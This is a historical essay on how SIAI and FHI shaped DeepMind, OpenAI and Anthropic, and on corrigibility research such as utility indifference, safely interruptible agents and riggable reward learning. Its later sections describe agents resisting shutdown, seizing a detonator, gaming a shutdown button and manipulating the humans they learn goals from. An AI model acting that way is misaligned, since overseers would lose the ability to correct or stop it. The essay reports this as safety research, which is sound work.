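Younger researchers have been more explicit about what moved them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has said that he read Yudkowsky's fan fiction at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. He still thought AI safety was rather weird and vague, and expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours at university persuaded him to try AI safety, and a year of internships, including one at FHI that he doesn't think achieved much, made it feel like a real career. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded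 the testing organization Apollo Research, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He started doing safety research seven years later, with the help of a grant.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, are the best examples of researchers who became worried because of what AI systems could do. Both had signed FLI's open letter in 2015, and Hinton had argued with Bostrom in person that year, so they had long known that some people were worried. They became alarmed only in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. When Hinton left Google that May, he said he had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away and no longer believed it. It struck him that copies of a digital system can share everything each of them learns, which human brains can't do. Bengio has said that after using ChatGPT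 he realized such machines might arrive much sooner than he had assumed, and he feared for his children and grandchild.

Neither man's explanation depends on Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and both had far more standing among AI researchers than anyone at SIAI or FHI. Their experience strongly supports the view that progress in AI would eventually have brought scientists to the subject by itself. But they changed their minds about five years after alignment had acquired large funders and teams at AI companies, so their change of mind can't explain how alignment gained that support.

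## What moved the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of the people who took the danger of advanced AI most seriously responded by founding companies to build it. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whose book *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a history of DeepMind, said at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that every one of the early AI laboratories began with people saying "we mustn't destroy humanity". If SIAI or FHI gave the founders that thought, it deserves some credit for the safety teams these companies later set up, and perhaps some blame for the founding of the companies themselves.

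### Shane Legg before DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a game designer and then a neuroscientist, and Suleyman had set up a helpline for young Muslims. Legg, a computer scientist, had worried publicly about AI for longer than either of them.

Ray Kurzweil, the optimistic forecaster, first led Legg to expect human-level machine intelligence soon. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than twenty years earlier, while working as a software engineer, and had put the chance of such intelligence by 2028 at 50%. He has not changed the date since. In 2003 he began a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, whose model of an ideal agent later attracted Jan Leike to the subject.

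Legg also had early links to SIAI. He had worked for Ben Goertzel, later SIAI's director of research. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He ended it by warning that a superintelligent machine would have almost absolute power, but said that careful preparation might avert a disaster. He very probably knew Yudkowsky's arguments by then, but we can't tell whether they first made him worry or only gave him more reasons to.

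In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. When asked how likely badly designed AI was to cause human extinction, he said the chance within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He wanted much more money to go into reducing the risk, but saw the larger obstacle as cultural. He thought serious study of the danger would stay on the fringe until people expected human-level AI in their own lifetimes.

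Legg's view of the danger was close to SIAI's, but he disagreed about the remedy. SIAI wanted to work out how to make an AI friendly before anyone built one. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he expected any abstract analysis of its safety to be "very shaky". One reader objected that people can check whether a design is safe without building it. That objection is fair if someone already has a design, but nobody had one in 2011.

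Legg's position gave people who worried about AI a reason to start building it. Shortly before DeepMind began, he suggested a sort of venture capital company for general AI, which would back several promising teams and drop any that made no progress. Its staff would develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team started to make serious progress, the staff would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. DeepMind did not take this form, but Legg later led its technical safety team. He also talked to job applicants about how soon general AI might arrive and what it might do, partly to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future.

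### The introduction to Peter Thiel

Hassabis had learned in the 1990s how hard it was to finance anything unusual in London. One investor he approached about his games company offered him a job as a currency trader. So in 2010 he and Legg went to San Francisco for SIAI's Singularity Summit. According to *Book Review*, a 2026 blog post about Mallaby's book, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Peter Thiel. Hassabis knew that Thiel was a strong chess player, so he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight before mentioning his company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, heard the pitch for the company and invested about $2 million, which Mallaby says bought half of it.

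SIAI provided the meeting place, the introduction and one of its own largest donors. Neither institute had a more direct effect on the founding of any AI company, but this effect had little to do with alignment. Thiel wanted AI sooner, and his $2 million investment was more than the total of his foundation's recorded gifts to SIAI and MIRI. Jaan Tallinn took no part in the first funding round, but his investment fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of DeepMind.

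Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis had no plan B, because nobody else was crazy enough to back a company whose first AI product was clearly more than a decade away. Even Thiel's own partners soon lost interest, since DeepMind had nothing to sell. If Mallaby is right, DeepMind could hardly have started in 2010 without SIAI. But he spent more than thirty hours interviewing Hassabis, and founders may well remember their first investor as the only possible one. After deep learning began to work in 2012, large companies started to compete for people who understood it, and Google, Facebook and Elon Musk all tried to buy DeepMind. SIAI's introduction may have given the company a head start of two or three years.

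FHI played no comparable part. Hassabis spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011, after DeepMind was founded, and FHI researchers wrote papers with DeepMind only later.

Hassabis's own concern seems to have had several sources. Mallaby is convinced it is sincere and attributes it partly to a fairly religious upbringing that left him with a strong sense that he should be good to others. In his book, Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of "the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that general AI would be safest if a single group built it. Hassabis imagined gathering the best scientists in a secluded place, as the Manhattan Project did. He was delighted that DeepMind's first office was near the London crossing where Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Mallaby calls the single-group idea a "singleton", which is Bostrom's term, but this does not show that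 Hassabis got the idea from Bostrom.

### What DeepMind asked of Google

By 2013 Hassabis was spending half his time raising money in California, and hated it. He had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, who said AI was amazing and would be central to Facebook. Hassabis tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those, so Hassabis lost interest, although Facebook offered more money than Google. He turned Musk down because Musk did not have enough computers. In early 2014 he sold DeepMind to Google for £400 million.

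Hassabis also bargained for a board to oversee how Google used DeepMind's technology. Suleyman was the founder keenest to press Google for it. One machine-learning researcher outside the company told the news site Re/code that the board smacked of self-aggrandizement, and that the field was "a hell of a long way" from having to worry about the ethics of AI.

The board is good evidence that the founders were worried, since they used some of their bargaining power to get it. That was about six months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, so the book can't have been the reason. The board is weaker evidence that they were thinking about alignment. Rules on how a company may use its technology can protect people from misuse, but they do not help much if the machine has the wrong goal.

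Hassabis invited Musk to take part in the arrangement, and the board held a tense meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also present. Musk and Hoffman then backed a rival laboratory, OpenAI, and Hassabis felt they had listened to DeepMind's plans in order to double-cross him. *Book Review* calls the oversight plan "a complete failure", since the board no longer exists and Google has fully absorbed DeepMind. Hassabis stepped back from running the laboratory in August 2026. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that employees saw the new management structure as moving power from London to Google's headquarters in California.

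### Altman, Musk and OpenAI

Musk first responded to the danger of AI by wanting to develop it himself. According to Mallaby, once Musk had recovered from Hassabis's remark about Mars, he said he thought he wanted to do AI too. After Musk failed to buy DeepMind, Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, suggested another way into the field.

Altman had already written, in *Machine intelligence, part 1* on 25 February 2015, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He argued that a superhuman machine would not have to hate people to kill them, just as people wash their hands because bacteria get in the way of their plans, not because they wish the bacteria ill. Most goals, he wrote, could make use of resources that humans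 now use, and a machine trying to preserve itself might be better off without humans.

This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis in everyday language. Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic and did not mention Yudkowsky. He also drew on his time as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

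The LessWrong page *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence* also reproduces a second post, in which Altman wanted governments to regulate the development of such machines. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would slow down the bad actors and speed up the good ones, because a great deal would depend on the first machine of this kind. At the end he thanked the people who had read his drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky and "especially" Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. Altman credited only Bostrom, but Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, had seen the text before the public did.

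Altman published the posts almost ten months before OpenAI launched, and probably before anyone had a firm plan for it, which counts against the suspicion of some people on LessWrong that he was only humoring those who worried about AI. He was not solemn about it, though. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, quotes him as saying in June that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In the same interview he said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research and development.

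Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project" for AI, the same comparison that appealed to Hassabis. Mallaby describes other emails in which the founders agreed that they were virtuous and Google was not, and planned to recruit Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best researchers, on that basis.

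These emails fit the fear in Altman's blog posts, but they also show distrust of Google, a motive that neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had supplied. Musk had personal reasons for it. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had told him at a party that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing people. Google had also beaten him to buying DeepMind. Mallaby thinks that Musk simply wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century, and Musk was certainly a bad loser. He began calling Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on.

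OpenAI launched in December 2015 with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and a promise to spread the benefits of AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Within a week, Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with LessWrong's readers, published an attack on it titled *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). The post imagines a nuclear device that any household could build, but that destroys half the world if the builder makes a slight mistake. The world's elites fear that one country will monopolize the device, so they send everyone the instructions, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

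The story is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because nobody in 2015 could have built a dangerous AI from published instructions. But it separates two fears that the founders had treated as one. Sharing the technology helps if the danger is that Google will control a powerful machine. But if the danger is that nobody will be able to control it, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued, sharing gives more people the chance to make the fatal mistake. OpenAI's founders had read or heard Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument, but they designed their company mainly around the fear of Google's control.

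### Altman's tweet about Yudkowsky

Altman gave a different account of OpenAI's origins in a tweet of 3 February 2023, which Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces. He wrote that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate general AI than anyone else. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funded when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". In a follow-up, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

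Altman was at least partly teasing. Yudkowsky had warned people for years not to build such machines, so the compliment was also an accusation. Later that month, just after Yudkowsky told a podcast audience that everyone was probably going to die, Altman posted a photograph of himself with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes. Smoking Robot called the exchange a "pissing match". The two men do not seem to have been close, since Yudkowsky had written in December 2022 that he could not remember meeting Altman.

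A tease can still be accurate, and the claim about DeepMind's funding matches the story of the Singularity Summit, which Mallaby reconstructed from his own interviews. The claim about getting people interested in general AI is also plausible, because LessWrong was one of the few places where anyone discussed it seriously before 2012. The claim about OpenAI is harder to support. In 2015, before he decided to start OpenAI, Altman named Bostrom. Yudkowsky may have mattered because Altman had read him years earlier, or because Musk and Altman wanted to overtake DeepMind, which Yudkowsky had helped get funded. "Critical" would be a fair word for his role through DeepMind, although it would not mean that he had persuaded anyone.

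### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Chris Olah, Jack Clark and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has said they left because of two beliefs they had formed while building OpenAI's language models. They believed that the models would keep improving, with almost no limit, as they were given more computing power, and that this would not be enough, so developers would also have to work on alignment. In a 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic said it existed because AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and its founders were not confident it would go well.

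This account doesn't depend on Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and Amodei's earlier work suggests some distance from them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which he wrote with Olah and others, mentions the debate about superintelligence only to say that researchers can discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios. It discusses cleaning robots that knock over vases or cover up messes so as not to see them, problems that engineers might have found on their own.

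The founders nevertheless lived among people whom the two institutes had influenced. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Dario Amodei was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in which Dustin Moskovitz also took part. Tallinn had learned about the danger from Yudkowsky's essays, so Anthropic's first funding, like DeepMind's, can be traced back to SIAI. But Thiel invested in DeepMind because he liked bold technology, while Tallinn had been giving money to reduce the risk from AI for more than ten years.

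Anthropic also made a stronger version of Legg's 2011 argument. In a 2023 statement, it said that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that they would be hard to study without access to such systems. A company that believes this has to keep up with its competitors to do its safety research. Critics can reply that each company that keeps up puts more pressure on the others.

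### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Legg saw this danger in the 2011 interview. Asked whether people were aware enough of the risk from AI, he said awareness was too low but "could well be a double edged sword". He thought that by the time the mainstream began to worry, companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

Ten years later, Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, passed on a similar worry in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen had told him that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, and so to speed up AI overall. Berger thought well-meaning people could have done harm in this way, and said he had not seen the movement grapple with it much. He did not say that Nielsen was right, or that the effect, if real, was clearly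 bad.

Taken literally, Nielsen's claim doesn't fit the dates, because effective altruism hardly existed in 2010. It is much more plausible as a claim about SIAI. It also explains how a warning might encourage the people it was meant to frighten. Anyone who argues that superintelligence could destroy the world must first argue that it is possible, perhaps soon, and that it would be enormously powerful. An ambitious reader may accept all that and conclude that he should be the one to build it. Bostrom's argument that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead makes being first seem even more important, and it evidently had that effect on Altman.

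Yudkowsky accepts much of the charge about OpenAI but blames its founders. He has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that nobody involved in it has done anything else as important. In his view, the people working on general AI had been getting along until Musk started a rival. He is kinder about DeepMind's founders. He has called Hassabis more clueful than many, and Legg more so still, but doubted that either had the power to stop Google from pushing ahead.

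His own record makes it awkward for him to blame others for trying to build such a machine. SIAI began as a plan to build one, and he has said he was never shy about wanting to do it himself if he could. He objected to people trying it without knowing how to make it safe. That is a real difference, but the founders of all three companies would have said they were the careful ones.

The usual defense is that somebody would have built these systems anyway, with less concern for safety. One commenter on LessWrong recalls expecting general AI to come out of finance, or from "blind mercenary orgs" such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook, and considers the leadership of DeepMind and OpenAI a clear improvement. This defense has considerable merit. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition without any help from SIAI's circle. Google's own researchers invented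 the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Page had been interested in AI for most of his life because his father had worked on it as an academic. With that much money and talent, Google would have pursued general AI even if Thiel and Hassabis had never talked about chess.

The defense works less well for the speed of the race, because two companies founded by people who were afraid of AI set off its acceleration. Mallaby reports that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in November 2022 because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Until then the leading companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models, but afterwards, he writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Hassabis told Mallaby that this was war and that OpenAI had parked its tanks on DeepMind's lawn. Within months, Google merged DeepMind with its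 other AI laboratory.

It is also hard to say how much more careful the founders' worries made their companies. DeepMind's oversight board no longer exists, and OpenAI lost many of its leading safety researchers when Anthropic's founders left. The safety teams are a more lasting result. Leike, Paul Christiano and Ramana Kumar all did alignment work at DeepMind or OpenAI, and much of the experimental research since 2016 needed the large models that only such companies had. Without those worries, Google would probably still have hired some people to make its systems work as intended, but I doubt that anyone there would have asked job applicants how they felt about human extinction, as Legg did in 2011.

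SIAI and FHI probably brought the race forward by a few years at most, and SIAI contributed more because it helped DeepMind at the start. Whether the safety teams justify that acceleration depends on how much they achieve before anyone builds a superintelligence. Anyone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that they will not achieve enough has good reason to regret the introduction to Thiel.

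## FHI's technical work with DeepMind

FHI had no real part in founding DeepMind, but by 2016 researchers from the two organizations were meeting every week to discuss AI safety and holding monthly seminars that alternated between Oxford and London. This was a serious commitment for FHI, which had about 24 people at the time, including research associates and support staff, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. The best-known joint paper is about how to interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruption, a problem that MIRI also worked on. If this research changed what DeepMind did, FHI would deserve credit for more than making the subject respectable.

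### The conference of January 2011

Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's first AI conference when DeepMind was a few months old. The conference ran from 14 to 17 January 2011 at two Oxford colleges, according to FHI's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also spoke, and the conference report, quoted in *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, describes them discussing the foresight needed to make AI safe and beneficial. Hassabis, who had met Yudkowsky the year before, could therefore have heard both institutes' arguments that weekend.

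FHI also polled the participants. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) report in *Machine Intelligence Survey* that 35 people answered, about 41% of those present. The median answer gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2050. Many participants gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that this was an informal poll of a self-selected group, but it does show that Hassabis was talking to people who mostly took the danger seriously already. His co-founder Shane Legg also took it seriously. The conference shows that FHI and DeepMind were in contact early, but there is no sign that it changed anyone's mind.

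### Armstrong's detonator

Before FHI hired him as a safety researcher in 2011, Stuart Armstrong had proposed a way to stop an AI from resisting its own destruction. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of betrayal. This gives less protection than it seems to, because a very intelligent AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

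Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's goals so that it would not care whether the explosives went off. Suppose the AI expects 100 units of whatever it values if they do not go off and only 10 if they do, which gives it a good reason to disarm them. Armstrong would add 90 units to the value of every outcome in which they go off. The AI then expects 100 either way and gains nothing by tampering with the detonator. He makes this correction separately for each possible history up to the explosion, so that the two expected values stay equal whatever the AI has done or learned by then.

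The method's main attraction is that the programmers do not need to understand the AI's goals, only to be able to change how it values one event. The AI might still turn on people, but it probably would not disable the detonator first, since that would complicate its plan for no gain. Armstrong preferred to connect the explosives to a random physical event, such as a quantum measurement, because the AI could not influence the odds. He also warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might get around the correction, for example by giving betrayal a higher value in situations the correction did not cover.

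The paper is the only technical report from 2010 in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*. But the problem did not begin at FHI. Armstrong cited two sources for the point that an AI would seize the detonator: Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* and a paper on oracles that he was writing with Bostrom and others.

### MIRI tests the idea

Four years later, MIRI's researchers examined Armstrong's method together with him. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Three of the four authors, including Yudkowsky, worked at MIRI, and Armstrong listed FHI as his only affiliation. MIRI announced the paper in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), and a workshop in Texas included it the following January.

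They reduced the problem to an agent with a shutdown button, and asked for five things:

1. The agent shuts down when the programmers press the button.
2. It does not try to stop them from pressing it.
3. It does not press the button itself or get them to press it.
4. It builds other machines, or new versions of itself, only if these obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job.

Armstrong's compensation seems at first to meet most of these conditions. The authors proved that an agent with a version of it would shut down when told to, and would not give up any of its normal reward to change the odds of someone pressing the button. But they found that the agent would still try to manipulate those odds in a subtler way.

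Suppose the agent's normal goal gives it 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, it expects 5 units. It could instead build a small mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The agent would still get 10 for heads. For tails, the arm would shut it down, and it would receive compensation equal to what it would expect with the button unpressed. Since the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, that compensation is also 10. The agent therefore values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. In this way, an indifferent agent comes to take large gambles. If it could not reach its own button, it might do something destructive after bad luck so that people would press the button.

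The method also fails the fourth condition. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machinery stop when somebody presses the button would take slightly more work. The agent would not do that work, however dangerous the machinery, because the compensation makes up for anything the agent loses in a shutdown. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and accept bad bets.

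Soares and colleagues doubted that adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button would work, because the agent would still have a reason to search for kinds of deception that the penalties did not cover. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They had no solution and called the problem "wide-open".

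The result was mostly negative but useful. The two institutes were working on the same problem, with an idea from Oxford and much of the criticism from Berkeley.

### How to interrupt a machine that learns

Armstrong next worked with Laurent Orseau, a research scientist at DeepMind. In their 2016 paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, they took on a narrower problem and solved it for some kinds of AI. They considered reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards.

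The first example in "Safely Interruptible Agents" is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying boxes in matters more to its designers, so it earns a bigger reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it back inside. Because going outside often ends without a reward, the robot may learn to stay inside and sort boxes, which nobody intended. A more capable robot might learn to disable the off switch. A robot that earns more after interruptions may instead learn to provoke them.

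Deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's experience can introduce a bias of its own. Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent a compensating reward. Orseau and Armstrong instead changed the agent's behavior. When an operator presses the button, the agent temporarily switches from its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) to an "interruption policy", such as stepping back from a cliff or standing still. This makes the interruption part of how the agent acts and leaves the task unchanged.

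Orseau and Armstrong specify when an interruption may start, what the agent does during it, and how likely the agent is to obey once someone has pressed the button. If an operator stopped a robot every time it came near a cliff, the robot might never learn what its own actions there would do, so they let it ignore the button sometimes, but less and less often. On one schedule that satisfies their proof, it could ignore the button 10% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 1% of the time after 10,000. An engineer might reasonably object to a stop button that fails one time in ten, and Orseau and Armstrong list a faster schedule among the open questions.

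An agent is "safely interruptible" if, despite these interruptions, it eventually performs its original task as well as possible, assuming no one interrupts it again. More exactly, from any point the agent has reached, the value of continuing with its own policy must approach the value of the best possible policy for that task. This must hold for any interruption policy and any rule about when to interrupt, as long as the probability of obeying rises to 100% on a suitable schedule.

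### An example with two rooms

Orseau and Armstrong use a tiny artificial task to show how an agent can fail this test. The task can be pictured as a robot in a building with two rooms. In room 1, the robot can earn 0.9 per step by staying or 1 by going to room 2. In room 2, it can also earn 1 per step, but an operator sometimes interrupts it and makes it do something that earns nothing. Each step of delay halves a reward's value to the robot.

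If the robot always stays in room 1, its total is 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + ..., or 1.8. If it goes to room 2 and nobody interrupts it, its total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., or 2, so it should go to room 2.

If the operator interrupts half the time in room 2, the robot still earns 1 for going there. On the next step it has an even chance of earning 1, which is worth 0.25 after the discount for waiting. Everything after that is worth at most 0.5, so the total is at most 1.75, less than the robot would get by staying.

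| | Stay in room 1 | Go to room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 1.8 | 2 |
| Operator interrupts half the time in room 2 | 1.8 | At most 1.75 |

A robot that counts the interruptions as part of its task will therefore stay in room 1, where the operator never interrupts it, because it gets more reward there. It can learn to do this without understanding the operator or wishing to survive.

Whether a real learning program falls into this trap depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates how good each action is in each situation. After every step, it revises the estimate using the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action available next, whether or not it takes that action. If the operator interrupts in room 2, the best action there is still worth 2, so the estimate for going to room 2 is correctly 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. Orseau and Armstrong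 proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, as long as it keeps exploring enough.

Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. In room 2 that is often the worthless action the operator has imposed, so the estimate falls to 1.75 or less and the robot learns to stay away. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa. After an interruption, the modified version updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy, as if the operator had not stepped in, so it learns the same thing as Q-learning.

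### How much the proof covers

The proof for Q-learning relies on the strong assumptions that the number of possible situations is finite and that the robot can get from any of them to any other. The second assumption rules out mistakes that nobody can undo, which are the main reason for wanting a stop button.

To get past these limits, Orseau and Armstrong also considered an idealized agent that no real machine could run, but that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. With small changes, this agent is also safely interruptible, though only in the weaker sense that its average shortfall disappears over time. They could not use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's better-known ideal agent, because it does not explore enough.

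They cited Omohundro and Bostrom for the worry that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown would reduce its reward, and they presented this result as a counterexample. The result does show that great intelligence alone doesn't force an agent to resist. But Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already given the agent the correct reward, which is a large part of the alignment problem. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again also has no obvious reason to keep its stop button working, or to build one into the machines it makes. So the gap that Soares and colleagues found in Armstrong's earlier method seems to remain.

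The paper drew a lot of attention for a piece of theory. FHI counted more than a hundred media articles about it, and Hassabis and Legg pinned tweets about it to the top of their profiles. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) called the paper "groundbreaking" and treated the problem as one part of corrigibility. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the definition to groups of agents that learn together, where an operator may interrupt one agent but not the others.

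### Which institute's work was it?

Armstrong's affiliations make it hard to treat this research as FHI's alone.

| Paper | Armstrong's affiliation | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| *Utility indifference*, 2010 | None given, but an FHI technical report | None |
| *Corrigibility*, 2015 | FHI | Three from MIRI |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents*, 2016 | FHI and MIRI | One from DeepMind |
| *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, 2020 | FHI and MIRI | Three from DeepMind |

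In 2016, MIRI introduced Stuart Armstrong as a MIRI research associate in *New paper* (2016). That same year, the Future of Humanity Institute called him one of its fellows and announced that Oxford academics were "teaming up with DeepMind".

In May 2016 ten people from MIRI flew to Oxford for a week-long workshop at FHI on controlling AI. FHI and MIRI then ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley. More than fifty people from 25 institutions attended. Jan Leike, whom FHI hired that year, presented a paper with two MIRI researchers at the same conference as Orseau and Armstrong's paper.

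FHI employed Armstrong and held the regular meetings with DeepMind, so it has the better claim to the collaboration. But the ideas had passed back and forth between Oxford and Berkeley for six years, starting with Yudkowsky's chapter. DeepMind benefited from both institutes' work when it collaborated with Armstrong.

### An agent that chooses its own goal

Researchers at FHI and DeepMind were still writing papers together in 2020. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examined agents that learn what people want while acting on what they have learned so far. Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind ten years earlier, was a co-author.

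Programmers often find it easier to let an agent learn its goal from people than to write the goal down. But an agent that can affect what people tell it may steer them toward a goal that is easier to achieve. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

If the parents agree with each other, it makes no difference which one the child asks. She is learning a fact that she cannot change, and the paper's term for this kind of learning is "uninfluenceable". But if she knows that her mother will say banker and her father will say doctor, she can choose her career by choosing whom to ask, and will ask her mother. This is hardly learning at all, and the paper's term for it is "riggable".

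In an awkward intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, and they may disagree. The child cannot make "banker" more likely by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is "unriggable", but the answer she gets may still depend on whom she asks.

For example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and its goal is to win with that color. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals, so that it must make the other side win. Each goal still has a one-half chance, so the agent has not rigged anything. But it will choose the swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

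The authors proved that uninfluenceable learning is unriggable, and that the reverse is true if the range of possible environments is large enough. They also found that an agent with a riggable learning process may choose actions certain to earn less reward under every goal it is considering, just to push what it learns in one direction. To prevent this, they proposed a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by basing the goal on what the agent would have learned if it had acted differently.

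This problem is closer to Bostrom's worries than the problem of interruption is, because the agent has an incentive to manipulate people. It is also closer to how companies came to train AI. By 2020 researchers were already using human judgments to train programs, and the paper cites that work as an approach that lets people correct mistakes but also gives an agent the chance to manipulate them.

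### What FHI did without DeepMind

FHI also did some technical research without DeepMind. Sandberg lists *Trial without Error* (2017), by William Saunders, Owain Evans and two others, among FHI's work on keeping a person involved while a program learns. In their approach, a person watches the program and blocks dangerous actions before they happen. This is more practical than Orseau and Armstrong's method when even one mistake is unacceptable, but the person has to recognize the danger in time. Evans also supervised FHI's machine learning interns and co-wrote an online textbook on modeling agents with programs.

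Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer at FHI, questioned whether so much of this research should be about agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that a collection of specialized services could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence, with little need for a single system that pursues its own goals. Karnofsky had raised a similar objection against SIAI in 2012. If Drexler was right, shutdown buttons for agents would matter less. FHI was therefore also publishing criticism of the approach behind its best-known work with DeepMind.

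### Did FHI change DeepMind?

The collaboration certainly influenced some of DeepMind's research. In 2017 DeepMind's researchers released a set of small test environments for AI safety, one of which checks whether a program learns to avoid interruption. An effect on the systems the company sells is much harder to find. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether their approach would work for "policy-search" methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly. Companies now usually train chatbots with such methods, so the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa do not apply to that training.

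The dates don't help much either, because Orseau and Armstrong finished their paper by June 2016, around the time DeepMind was building up its safety team. FHI may have encouraged DeepMind to expand the team, or DeepMind may have wanted to talk to FHI because it had already decided to expand.

The second explanation is more convincing. Legg was worried about AI before DeepMind existed, and Orseau came to the subject independently of FHI. In 2011, the year FHI hired Armstrong, Orseau and Mark Ring published a paper on how intelligent agents might defeat the purpose of any reward function. With Legg and Orseau, DeepMind would probably have studied interruption at some point, though perhaps not in 2016 or in this form. Armstrong brought a problem he had been working on for six years.

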